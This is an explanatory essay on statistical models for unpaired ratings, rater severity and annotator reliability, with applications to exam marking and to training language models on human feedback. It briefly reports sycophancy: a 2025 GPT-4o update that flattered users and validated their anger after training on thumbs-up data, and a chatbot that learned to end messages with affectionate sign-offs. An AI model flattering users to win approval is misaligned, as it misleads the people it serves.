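# Estimating preferences and annotator reliability from unpaired ratings

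## What an unpaired rating tells us and what it leaves open

An unpaired rating is a judgement of one item on its own, such as a diner's four stars for a restaurant, a teacher's B+ on an essay, or a user's thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer. A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better, as when an optician asks which of two lenses is clearer. People use both to find out how good things are when no instrument can measure it. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1920s, economists study a version of it in how shoppers choose, and developers now train language models on both kinds of judgement. Comparisons have the tidier theory, but ratings are much easier to collect. The difficulty with ratings is that a low mark can come from a poor essay or from a strict teacher, and we can't tell which from the mark alone.

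The models in this field assume that each item has a *latent utility*, a number that nobody observes. The higher it is, the more likely the item is to get a good rating or win a comparison. For example, an essay's latent utility is its quality, which teachers' marks reflect imperfectly.

A *threshold* is the point on the latent scale above which a rater moves to the next category. For the teacher, it is the quality at which her grade changes from B to A. With only two categories, it is the point where "bad" turns into "good". *Severity* is how far a rater's thresholds lie above those of other raters. A driving examiner who fails candidates his colleagues would pass is severe, even if he would rank the candidates exactly as they do. *Reliability* is how closely a rater's labels follow the latent utility rather than chance. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is still reliable,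 and subtracting two kilos corrects it, but no fixed correction works for an unreliable scale that shows a different weight each time someone steps on it.

### The Bradley–Terry model of a comparison

The usual model of a comparison goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who wanted to measure things that have no physical size, such as the seriousness of crimes or the excellence of handwriting. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) explains the model for examiners who compare exam scripts. Thurstone assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time a judge considers it, and that these impressions scatter around a central value, which is the object's place on the scale. A judge comparing two essays picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. The better essay usually wins, but the worse one sometimes does because the two ranges of impressions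 overlap.

Thurstone used the normal curve for the scatter. Bradley and Terry in 1952, and Luce in 1959, proposed a version with the logistic function, which is easier to handle and, after a change of unit, gives probabilities within 0.01 of Thurstone's. In this version the probability that item A beats item B is

P(A beats B) = σ(u_A − u_B), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here u_A and u_B are the latent utilities, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 50%, σ(1) is 73%, σ(2) is 88% and σ(−1) is 27%.

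Rearranging the formula shows that the gap in utility between A and B equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so log-odds can be added and subtracted across pairs. If A beats C with log-odds of 1.5, and B beats C with log-odds of 0.5, then A should beat B with log-odds of 1, even if no judge compared A with B. This is why, as Bramley stresses, a study can leave out many pairs and still place all its scripts on one scale.

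### The threshold model of approval

A thumbs-up needs one more quantity. If c_j is the threshold of rater j, then

P(rater j approves) = σ(u − c_j).

A rater approves an item exactly at their threshold half the time, and more often as the item's utility rises above it. Rasch suggested the same formula for right and wrong answers in intelligence tests, with a person's ability in place of u and a question's difficulty in place of c_j. A later extension, the many-facet Rasch model, handles graded marks from many examiners.

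The two formulas have the same form, and Andrich explained why in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978). A person who judges a single item compares it with a private standard instead of a second item, so the threshold c_j takes the place of u_B.

When rater j compares A with B, both items meet the same private standard. Item A stands at u_A − c_j, item B at u_B − c_j, and the difference is

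(u_A − c_j) − (u_B − c_j) = u_A − u_B.

In a paired comparison, the judge's threshold cancels when one item is subtracted from the other. A rating has no second item to subtract, so the threshold remains. Thurstone had noticed the effect in 1927, when he wrote that a judge in a generous mood will find a little more excellence than usual in both of two handwriting specimens. He treated it as a correlation between errors, but in practice assumed that the correlation was zero. The assumption made sense once Andrich gave the mood its own parameter, because comparing two items eliminates that parameter before any analysis begins.

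With ratings, the analyst has to eliminate the rater's threshold c_j afterwards, and can do so if one rater has rated both items. The analyst keeps only the cases in which the rater approved exactly one of the two. The odds of approving only A rather than only B are e^(u_A − c_j) / e^(u_B − c_j) = e^(u_A − u_B). The approved item in these cases is therefore A with probability σ(u_A − u_B), which is the Bradley–Terry formula and doesn't contain the threshold. This derivation assumes that the rater's threshold is the same for both ratings. In a comparison, the rater's mood affects both items equally, but the threshold of a rater who marks one answer on Monday morning and the other on Friday evening may well have changed in between.

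### Two answers and two raters

A small example shows how badly things can go without that overlap. A chatbot has produced two answers: answer 1 has a utility of 0.5 and answer 2 a utility of −0.5, so answer 1 is better. There is a severe rater with a threshold of 1 and a lenient rater with a threshold of −1. The threshold model gives these approval rates:

| | Answer 1 (u = 0.5) | Answer 2 (u = −0.5) |
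|---|---|---|
| Severe rater (c = 1) | 38% | 18% |
| Lenient rater (c = −1) | 82% | 62% |

Each rater approves answer 1 more often than answer 2. But suppose that only the severe rater sees answer 1 and only the lenient rater sees answer 2. The better answer then has an approval rate of 38% and the worse one 62%, so ranking by approval rate puts them in the wrong order. If either rater compared the two answers directly, they would choose answer 1 with probability σ(0.5 − (−0.5)) = σ(1), or 73%.

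Another ten thousand ratings of the same sort would estimate the 38% and the 62% more precisely, but would not show which answer has the higher utility. No statistical method can recover the order from these two rates alone, because different thresholds and utilities can produce the same rates. If both raters had a threshold of 0, answer 1 had a utility of −0.5 and answer 2 had a utility of 0.5, the rates would again be 38% and 62%, but ranking the answers by their rates would then give the correct order.

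These ratings lack overlap in who rated what. If both raters see both answers, the average approval rates are 60% and 40%, in the correct order. Split verdicts, where a rater approves only one of the two answers, also favor answer 1. The severe rater approves only answer 1 in 30.9% of cases and only answer 2 in 11.4%, a split of 73% to 27%, and the lenient rater's figures are the same. On a public chatbot, however, people mostly rate the answers to their own prompts, so ratings usually don't overlap.

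### What the threshold adds

In the remaining 58% of cases, the rater gives both answers the same verdict, so we can't tell from these ratings which answer is better. We can still learn how strict each rater is, which no comparison can show, because the severe rater mostly rejects both answers and the lenient rater mostly approves both.

A comparison depends only on the difference between two utilities. If we raise both answers' utilities in the example by 3, a rater with a threshold of 0 approves them 97% and 92% of the time. If we instead lower both by 3 from their original values, the same rater approves them 8% and 3% of the time. Answer 1 has a 73% chance of winning the comparison before and after either change. Bramley counts this as an advantage for exam boards that want to know whether one board's scripts are better than another's, since it does not matter how good the judges think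 the scripts are in absolute terms. It is less of an advantage when both answers recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, because a judge can pick the less dangerous one and the record will show a winner without showing that both are dangerous.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for language models in *KTO*. Adding the same amount to the reward of every possible answer to a given prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the model that the standard training procedure would ideally produce. It does change the value that people get from the answers, at least if that value follows a logistic curve around a reference point. A training method can therefore fit the comparisons perfectly without capturing whether people are satisfied with the answers.

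Knowing where acceptability begins matters most when a system can choose to show nothing. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a simplified version of the reward used to train the model: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which exceeds the reward for showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The company reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Comparisons between pairs of suggestions could have taught the model which edit to prefer, but not when to show none.

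A rating of "acceptable" places an item relative to the rater's own standard. Adding 3 to every utility and every threshold would leave all the approval rates unchanged, so locating items on a common scale requires further assumptions or a fixed point outside the ratings.

### How language models learn from human judgements

Developers of language models rely on such judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They first train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Then they fine-tune it, continuing the training on a smaller set, typically instructions with suitable answers, and keep a frozen copy as the *reference model*. People judge the model's answers, usually by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developers use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit these picks with a *reward model*, which gives any new answer a numerical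 score. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Training also penalises the language model for moving away from the reference model, because training for reward alone may make its answers ungrammatical, among other problems. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Paired comparisons take more work to collect than single ratings, because someone has to produce two answers to the same prompt and a person has to read both. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one prompt and one answer, as *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) points out, so it doesn't require a second answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues, whose method KTO trains a language model directly on good/bad labels, call such data "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect". Users produce it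 while doing something else. For example, Cursor's model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain, and users accept or reject every suggestion it shows.

Even a rare signal provides enough training data at high volume. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to predict whether users will attach a heart to a message from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, but the training set has a million examples, with the share that have a heart raised to 10%. In the threshold model, this increase adds about 4.7 to the log-odds of a heart for every message, as if all users had lowered their thresholds by the same amount. The ranking of messages stays the same, but the predicted probabilities no longer match how often users leave a heart.

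### Quality, use of the scale, and noise

A user's thumbs-down on an answer could mean that the answer is bad, that the user has a high threshold for approval, or that the user would have approved the same answer on most other days. One label is not enough to separate the item's quality from the rater's use of the scale and from noise.

In these models, quality means whatever affects the ratings, which may not be what the people collecting them meant to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this signal as often useful, but says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and likely amplified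 the problem, alongside other changes made at the same time. Han and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained their model too heavily on hearts, and it began ending messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Correcting for severe and lenient raters would not have fixed either problem, because users really did like the responses they approved.

A rater's use of the scale includes the decision to rate at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as copying an answer to the clipboard. In their model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act, and that inclination varies with the kind of conversation. People copy good factual answers but rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoy it. Silence can therefore follow an answer the user liked, and a trainer who counts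 it as a thumbs-down will penalise small talk because people rarely respond to it that way. The Meta reward model is open to this objection because it labels every message without a heart as a 0.

The threshold model already allows for noise, since it gives only the probability of each label. To let raters differ in reliability, one can multiply u − c_j by a number for each rater. When the number is large, the labels almost always follow the utility, and when it is zero, they are random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for noise in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, by finding cases where the same person had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. One annotator gave the exchange "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 at different times. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683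 such pairs, about a fifth, but for the median annotator the share was 56%. Both figures can be right only if the annotators who contributed many pairs were much more consistent than the rest, so the median annotator's figure probably rests on very few pairs and deserves some caution.

The unknowns can also be correlated. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent annotators to reduce noise therefore also makes the panel more severe, and in their data this reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

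## Separating an item's quality from a rater's severity

A thumbs-up needs one threshold, but a mark from 1 to 5 needs four, one between each mark and the next. Thurstone also addressed this case with his method of successive intervals, in which people sort objects into ordered piles (handwriting specimens from worst to best, for example). *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models* (Adams and Messick, 1957) sets out the method's assumptions. As in Thurstone's model of comparisons, the impressions an object makes are normally distributed, and the thresholds between piles are fixed points on the same scale. An object lands in the third pile when its impression falls between the second and third thresholds. The piles can have different widths, and the analyst estimates both the thresholds and the objects' positions from the share of judgements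 in each pile. Torgerson later let the thresholds vary randomly too, and the general form of the model is called the law of categorical judgment.

### Two models for ordered categories

If we replace the normal curve with a logistic one, we get the *ordered logit*. Write t_k for the threshold that an item has to pass to reach category k. Then

P(rating ≥ k) = σ(u − t_k)

P(rating = k) = σ(u − t_k) − σ(u − t_(k+1)).

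The first line is the approval formula with "at least k" in place of a thumbs-up. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, developed the idea for exam questions that earn partial marks, and her *graded response model* usually has the form

P(rating ≥ k) = σ(1.7(aθ − b_k)).

Here θ is the latent value, b_k sets the threshold for category k, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. The factor of 1.7 brings the logistic curve close to the normal one. When 1.7a equals 1, the model is the ordered logit.

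Masters's *partial credit model*, from *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring* (1982), compares each category only with the one below it:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = u − d_k.

Category 1 has a weight of 1, and each later category's weight is the previous category's weight multiplied by e^(u − d_k). Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities.

Suppose an essay has a utility of 1 and the four thresholds are −2, 0, 1 and 3. In the graded response model, the chances of getting at least a 2, 3, 4 and 5 are σ(3), σ(1), σ(0) and σ(−2), or 95%, 73%, 50% and 12%. The chance of each exact mark is the difference between neighbouring chances. In the partial credit model, the chances of marks 1 to 5 are proportional to 1, e³, e⁴, e⁴ and e².

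| Mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded response | 4.7% | 22.2% | 23.1% | 38.1% | 11.9% |
| Partial credit | 0.7% | 14.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 5.4% |

The essay's utility equals the threshold between 3 and 4 in both rows, but the two models define this threshold differently. In the graded response model, an essay at the threshold has an even chance of getting a 4 or better. In the partial credit model, it is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4.

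Verhelst and Verstralen argue in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* that d_k should not be read as the difficulty of the step from one mark to the next. One problem with that reading is that d_k can fall as k rises. If raters give an essay a 2 in 40% of cases, a 3 in 10% and a 4 in 40%, then d_3 is 1.4 above the essay's utility and d_4 is 1.4 below it, which means only that raters seldom use the 3. Samejima's thresholds can't cross in this way, because an essay can't be more likely to get at least a 4 than at least a 3.

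Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in their tutorial *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, find it hard to think of a natural process that would lead people to choose between neighbouring categories. They regard models that assume such a choice as a mathematical convenience, though large testing programmes such as PISA rely on them. It is often unclear from the data which of the two kinds of model is better. Vuorre's workshop notes, *Ordinal Models*, fit both to 1,160 festivalgoers' ratings of their mood on a six-point scale, and the difference in predictive accuracy was about as large as its uncertainty. The mathematical convenience matters more when the model includes raters, because a rater's severity can then be one more term to subtract.

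### Why average ratings can mislead

Most people who analyse ratings skip all this and average the numbers. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked up every article in three psychology journals that mentioned the "Likert" scale, the row of options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All the articles that analysed such data treated the categories as ordinary numbers. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can produce a difference where there is none, hide a real one, or reverse its direction. Averaging the answers to several questions doesn't fix this.

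A reversal can happen when opinions about one item are more spread out than opinions about another. Suppose viewers' impressions of a crowd-pleaser average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while their impressions of a cult film average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Viewers give at least two stars if their impression is above −3, three above −2, four above −1 and five above 0. The crowd-pleaser gets five stars from 84% of viewers and four from nearly all the rest, for an average of 4.84. The cult film gets five stars from only 69%, and its average is 4.44. Viewers on average thought more of the cult film, but its rating is lower because its fans could not give it more than five stars, while those who disliked it could give it one or two. A figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* maps where such reversals occur.

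A t-test and an ordinal model can also point in opposite directions on real ratings. In Vuorre's notes, a t-test on the IMDb ratings of two films put one film's average 0.14 standard deviations higher, while an ordinal model put the same film 0.20 lower, and neither interval included zero. Vuorre acknowledges that the example is cherry-picked and that nobody knows how common such cases are.

The cult film's lead also depends on assuming that the normal curve continues above the top threshold, because we have no ratings above five stars. Samejima points out that we could stretch or squeeze the latent scale without changing the order of anything on it, and that we can't say which version is right without some outside criterion. If we squeezed the part of the scale above 0 enough, the crowd-pleaser would have the higher average.

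Adams and Messick reply to critics of Thurstone that the normal curve can be tested if people have sorted at least two objects into the same set of categories. Suppose 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% of the marks for one essay are at or below 1, 2, 3 and 4. On a normal curve, these shares lie at −1, 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the mean. For a second essay, the shares are 16%, 31%, 50% and 69%, which lie at −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Each increase of 1 in the first series matches an increase of 0.5 in the second, so both essays fit normal curves with the same thresholds, and opinions about the second are twice as spread out. If the paired values did not lie on a straight line, no pair of normal curves would fit. Kornbrot (1978), in *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, tested the logistic version on loudness ratings in eight categories from only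 two undergraduates and found no significant departures. Such tests check the curve only between the outermost thresholds, so they do not cover the cult film's fans, who are beyond them.

When two items have the same spread and the same raters, the average rating ranks them correctly, because a higher utility raises the chance of reaching each category. But the average distorts the distances between them. Most exam boards can't have the same examiners mark every script, so they need to know how the examiners differ.

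### The many-facet Rasch model

The *many-facet Rasch model*, which John Michael Linacre developed in the late 1980s, extends the partial credit model to raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk.

The left-hand side is the log-odds that rater j gives item n category k rather than the category below. The terms on the right are:

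- θ_n, the quality of item n, such as one candidate's essay. This is the latent utility u.
- δ_i, the difficulty of criterion i. Essays may find it harder to score well on argument than on spelling.
- ρ_j, the severity of rater j.
- τ_jk, rater j's own threshold between categories k−1 and k, relative to that rater's overall severity.

The last two terms overlap, since raising all of a rater's thresholds by 1 is the same as raising their severity by 1. To remove this overlap, analysts usually make each rater's τ values average zero. Severity then sets the point at which the lowest and highest categories are equally likely. Linacre derives this property of such models in *The Partial Credit Model and the One-Item Rating Scale Model*. With two categories and one criterion, the model reduces to σ(u − c_j).

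A rater whose severity is higher by 1 tends to give every item lower marks. For the essay in the table, the partial credit model's probabilities become 5.4%, 39.7%, 39.7%, 14.6% and 0.7%, and the average mark falls from 3.34 to 2.66.

Some raters instead crowd their marks towards the middle of the scale and have thresholds that lie further apart. With the original thresholds, an excellent essay with a utility of 3 gets a 5 in 47% of cases. If the thresholds lie twice as far from their average, it gets a 5 in 6% of cases and a 4 in 76%. A rater with these wider thresholds is too hard on excellent essays and too lenient on terrible ones, so no single correction for severity would help. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure crowding by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, which is larger for raters who keep to the middle, although they describe the spacing the wrong way round in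 another sentence.

Exam boards can cause marks to crowd toward the middle of the scale. Linacre (1998), in *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, describes the common practice of having two people mark each script and calling in a third if their marks differ by more than one point. Markers who disagree too often risk losing the job, so they avoid the extremes when in doubt. The marks then agree closely and the exam appears very reliable, but the agreement comes from the rule. Two severe markers can also agree perfectly on a lower mark than two lenient markers would have given.

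Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) applied the model to an exam for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen trained judges rated 287 candidates on 15 tasks, from 0 for unacceptable to 3 for above average. The judges' severities varied far more than chance would produce, from −0.35 to 0.51. For the same performance, the most lenient judge's odds of giving a 3 rather than a 2 were about 2.4 times those of the most severe judge.

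One candidate scored 25 points out of 45 and another scored 33, so a pass mark of 30 would have failed the first and passed the second. After correction for severity, their estimated abilities were 0.43 and 0.41. Linacre and colleagues describe the candidate with 25 points as the more able, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.27, so we can conclude only that the eight-point gap gives no reason to prefer the other candidate. This pair is an extreme case. Across all candidates, the raw scores and corrected estimates had a rank correlation of 0.976, so the correction mattered mainly to those near the pass mark who had an unusual set of judges.

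Giving each judge personal thresholds made even less difference. The estimated severities spread to about twice their former range, but the candidates' order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998). Linacre and colleagues concluded that common thresholds were good enough for a well-trained panel. Personal thresholds also have to be estimated for every new judge.

### Linking raters through shared items

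The severe and lenient raters of the two chatbot answers show how the model divides up the credit. If both judge both answers, the log-odds of approval are:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Severe rater | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 | |

The answers differ by 1 for every rater, and the raters differ by 2 on every answer. If we set the raters' average threshold to zero, we recover the thresholds of 1 and −1 and the utilities of 0.5 and −0.5.

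Three of the four cells would be enough. If the severe rater had not seen answer 2, the lenient rater's row would still give the gap between the answers, and the column for answer 1 would still give the gap between the raters. With only the severe rater's −0.5 for answer 1 and the lenient rater's 0.5 for answer 2, we have one equation for two unknowns:

(u_1 − u_2) − (c_severe − c_lenient) = −1.

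Each extra point of quality for answer 1 can be offset by an extra point of severity in its rater.

*Linkage* is the overlap that rules out such trade-offs. Raters don't all have to mark the same scripts. If Anna and Ben have marked some of the same scripts, and so have Ben and Carla, then Anna and Carla are on one scale. Long chains are less precise because the errors add up. If each link has a standard error of 0.2, the standard error for a chain of ten independent links is 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63, which is more than most differences between the judges of the histotechnology exam. Adding raters per item doesn't help if they fall into separate groups. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per item but warn that a group whose items nobody else rates still causes problems.

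The histotechnology exam had linkage even though no performance received two ratings. The board divided the 15 tasks into three groups of five, gave each candidate a different judge for each group, and rotated the judges so that each judge rated every task. Because three judges rated each candidate, the candidates linked the judges. If one judge had instead rated everybody's first task and another everybody's second, a low average on the second task could have meant either a hard task or a harsh judge. Linacre's alternative is to have all judges mark the same few benchmark essays or videotapes.

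An exam board that can't arrange any overlap between markers can assign scripts at random. Each marker's pile is then of roughly equal quality, and a marker whose average is lower than the others' is probably more severe. But chance differences between piles can look like differences in severity. If script quality has a standard deviation of 1, the average quality of a random pile of 25 scripts has a standard error of 0.2, and reducing this to 0.05 takes 400 scripts. The method also requires random assignment. Most people who review restaurants online chose where to eat, so a reviewer with low average marks may be severe or may have gone to bad restaurants.

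### Scale use in surveys

In a satisfaction survey, everyone answers the same questions, but each respondent is rating their own experience. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming Scale Usage Heterogeneity*, studied a survey of this kind, in which about 1,800 businesses rated a Yellow Pages advertising product on ten questions from 1 to 10. In their model, respondent i's latent answer to question q is

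y_iq = m_q + a_i + b_i z_iq.

Here m_q is the general level for the question and z_iq is the respondent's departure from it. The shift a_i moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the stretch b_i spreads them out or draws them together. The same thresholds divide everyone's latent answers into ten categories. The shift works like severity with the sign reversed, and a small stretch produces crowding.

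Differences in scale use create correlations between unrelated questions. Suppose satisfaction with price and satisfaction with service are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, and respondents' shifts have a variance of 0.5. People who like high numbers give them to both questions, so the latent answers have a correlation of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. A manager might conclude that better service would make customers happier about prices. Rossi and his co-authors found that the correction greatly changed the correlations in the survey, and that the corrected ratings were more closely related to what customers actually bought. The closer relation to purchases is good evidence for the correction, since purchases don't depend on how people fill in scales.

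It is hard to distinguish a business that was pleased with everything from one that tends to choose high ratings, because both give much the same answers. The model separates them using assumptions about how shifts and opinions vary, and its correction for scale use can also remove some real satisfaction. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by having every respondent rate the same fictional case, called an *anchoring vignette*.

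### Raters with few ratings

The most severe histotechnology judge gave 340 ratings, and the standard error of the estimated severity was only 0.08. A judge who gave five ratings might look extremely severe after two weak candidates. *Partial pooling* deals with this by pulling each rater's estimate towards the average of the panel, and pulling hardest where the data are thinnest:

pooled severity = w_j × (rater j's own estimate) + (1 − w_j) × (panel average)

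w_j = s² / (s² + e_j²).

Here s is the standard deviation of true severity across raters, and e_j is the standard error of rater j's own estimate. If raters are about equally severe, s is small and the panel average gets most of the weight. As rater j gives more ratings, e_j shrinks and w_j approaches 1.

The published severities have a standard deviation of 0.24, and removing estimation error leaves about 0.22 for s. With a panel average of zero, a rough calculation shows that pooling would shrink the most severe judge's estimate from 0.51 to 0.45, or 88% of its original value. If the same 0.51 had come from 50 ratings, its standard error would have been about 0.21 and the pooled estimate 0.27. With five ratings, these would have been 0.66 and 0.05.

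If a judge with only five ratings is truly severe, pooling gives that judge's candidates almost no correction, which may seem unfair to them. But an estimate based only on the judge's own ratings would be worse. Its typical error is 0.66, which is larger than any severity in the panel, compared with 0.21 for the pooled estimate. Pooling is harder to defend if the new judge comes from a different population. The average for experienced examiners is a poor guess for a trainee, so the formula should use the average for other trainees instead.

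Personal thresholds need pooling even more than severities do. Vuorre's notes fit two models to the festival survey. In the first, the six events shared one set of thresholds and differed only by a partially pooled shift, and the lowest threshold was −2.87 (95% interval −3.30 to −2.41). In the second, each event had its own thresholds, and the first event's lowest was −6.00 (95% interval −15.40 to −1.66). Only five people across all six events had chosen the lowest mood, which left almost no data for estimating a separate lowest threshold for each event.

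Partial pooling also produces an estimate when there is no linkage, and this is dangerous. Suppose we apply it to the unlinked pair of chatbot ratings and assume that answers and raters vary equally. The model attributes half of the observed gap of −1 to the answers and half to the raters, so it puts answer 1 below answer 2 by 0.5. In fact, answer 1 is better by 1. The split comes entirely from the assumption that the answers the severe rater scored are, on average, no better than those the lenient rater scored. Random assignment would justify that assumption, but most other ways of collecting ratings would not.

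### Checking the assumptions

Once both raters have judged both answers, there are four log-odds but only three quantities to estimate: the gap between the answers, the gap between the raters and the overall level. The extra value lets us check the model's assumption that both raters see the same gap between the answers, which is 1 in the example. If the severe rater's log-odds had been −1.5 for answer 1 and −0.5 for answer 2, the model would have estimated the answers to be equal even though each rater preferred a different one, because correcting for severity can't resolve a disagreement about which answer is better.

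Analysts don't see the log-odds, and with only one thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each pairing of rater and item, they can't tell an interaction between the two from chance. They can look for patterns that recur across many items, such as an examiner who is severe about spelling and lenient about argument. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the same rater's estimated severity varied with the AI system that wrote the summaries, though some of those estimates rest on small samples.

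Severity also has to stay the same over time. If an examiner's severity rises steadily from −0.5 on Monday to 0.5 on Friday, the model estimates her average severity as 0 and makes no correction, so Monday's candidates gain half a point on the latent scale and Friday's lose half a point. A board can estimate each day's severity separately, but then it needs linkage between days as well as between examiners, for example by including the same benchmark scripts in every day's pile.

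The assumption of a single dimension of quality is especially important where candidates provide the linkage. Some histotechnology candidates were probably better at the first five tasks than at the last five, and the model treats this as a difference between their judges. Because the combinations of judges varied, these errors should mostly average out over the dozens of candidates each judge saw, but they would not have if the same judges had always rated the same tasks. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, recommend looking for patterns in what the model fails to explain. If candidates who do better than predicted on one practical task also tend to do so on the other practical tasks, there is probably a second dimension.

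The model also assumes that ratings are independent once quality and severity are known. This assumption fails when an examiner forms one overall impression of an essay and therefore gives similar marks for grammar, structure, argument and style. The four marks then carry an amount of information closer to that of one independent rating than four. In the worst case, the true standard error is twice the reported one.

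To check individual raters, analysts compare how far their ratings stray from the model's predictions with how far they would be expected to stray by chance. The usual statistic is 1 for a rater who fits the model, higher for an erratic rater and lower for one who is too predictable. In the histotechnology exam, the four most lenient judges had values between 1.22 and 1.33 under common thresholds, which made them look somewhat erratic. With personal thresholds, the same four had values between 0.90 and 1.08. They had used the top category more than the common thresholds allowed, and this showed up as noise in the model with common thresholds.

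## Estimating a rater's reliability without knowing the right answers

The histotechnology judges looked erratic only compared with the rest of their panel, and the panel could be wrong. Raters are usually needed because there is no answer key, so we can't measure their accuracy by counting mistakes. Assfalg and Erdfelder (2012) give the example of eyewitnesses who agree on some details of a robbery and disagree on others. Agreement between raters is still enough to estimate how accurate each one is, as long as they make their mistakes independently.

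### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose three people label chatbot answers as good or bad. Each answer now has a true label instead of a latent utility, and half the answers are truly good. Rater a is right with probability p_a, whatever the true label is.

Count a good label as +1 and a bad one as −1. Rater a's label is then t × e_a, where t is the true label and e_a is +1 if the rater is right and −1 if the rater is wrong. When we multiply the labels of raters a and b, the true label cancels because t × t is always 1, which leaves e_a × e_b. The average of e_a is p_a − (1 − p_a), or 2p_a − 1. With independent mistakes, the average of the product is the product of the averages. It is also the correlation between the two raters, because the labels average zero and have a variance of 1:

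correlation of a and b = (2p_a − 1)(2p_b − 1).

Say that rater a has a correlation of 0.16 with each of the other two, who have a correlation of 0.04 with each other. If we multiply a's two correlations and divide by the third, everything except a's accuracy cancels:

(2p_a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64.

So 2p_a − 1 is 0.8, which means rater a is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.16 by 0.8 gives 2p − 1 = 0.2 for each of the other raters, so they are right 60% of the time.

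Two raters would not be enough, because they provide only one correlation from which to estimate two unknown accuracies. A correlation of 0.16 fits accuracies of 90% and 60%, 70% and 70%, or 100% and 58%.

Even with three raters, the square root of 0.64 could be −0.8 instead of 0.8. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% produce the same three correlations as 90%, 60% and 60%, because reversing every label doesn't change how often the raters agree. We therefore have to assume that the raters are generally better than chance, and we can't check this from the labels.

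Weak raters also require a lot of data. With 100 items, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so we couldn't tell a correlation of 0.04 from zero, and dividing by the estimate could give almost any answer. More raters help, because 20 raters provide 190 correlations for only 20 unknown reliabilities.

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, used the same idea to find out which informants know most about their culture. An informant's *competence* is the probability that they know an answer instead of guessing it. For true-or-false questions, it equals 2p − 1, where p is the informant's accuracy, so accuracies of 90% and 60% give competences of 0.8 and 0.2. They gave 41 students a quiz of 40 such questions and estimated each student's competence using only the agreement between students. These estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with those calculated from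 the answer key. On two multiple-choice psychology exams, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Raters often make one kind of mistake more than another. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this for patient records, where clinicians may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true value. It gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely the rater is to give each label for each true category. In the photo-labeling example in *HITSnDIFFs* (2024), one entry would be the chance that a particular person says "dog" when the animal is a cat.

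If we knew the true categories, we could fill in the matrices by counting. If we knew the matrices, we could work out the probable categories. The *EM algorithm* (for expectation and maximisation) starts from a guess, often the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the matrices fixed and calculate the probability of each true category for every item. For category k, multiply the share of items in k by the probability, for each rater, of the label that rater gave if k is true. Then divide by the total over all categories.
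2. Keep these probabilities fixed and re-estimate the matrices. Rater j's entry for true category k and label l is the sum of the probabilities of k over the items that j labelled l, divided by the same sum over all the items j labelled. The new share of category k is its average probability across items.

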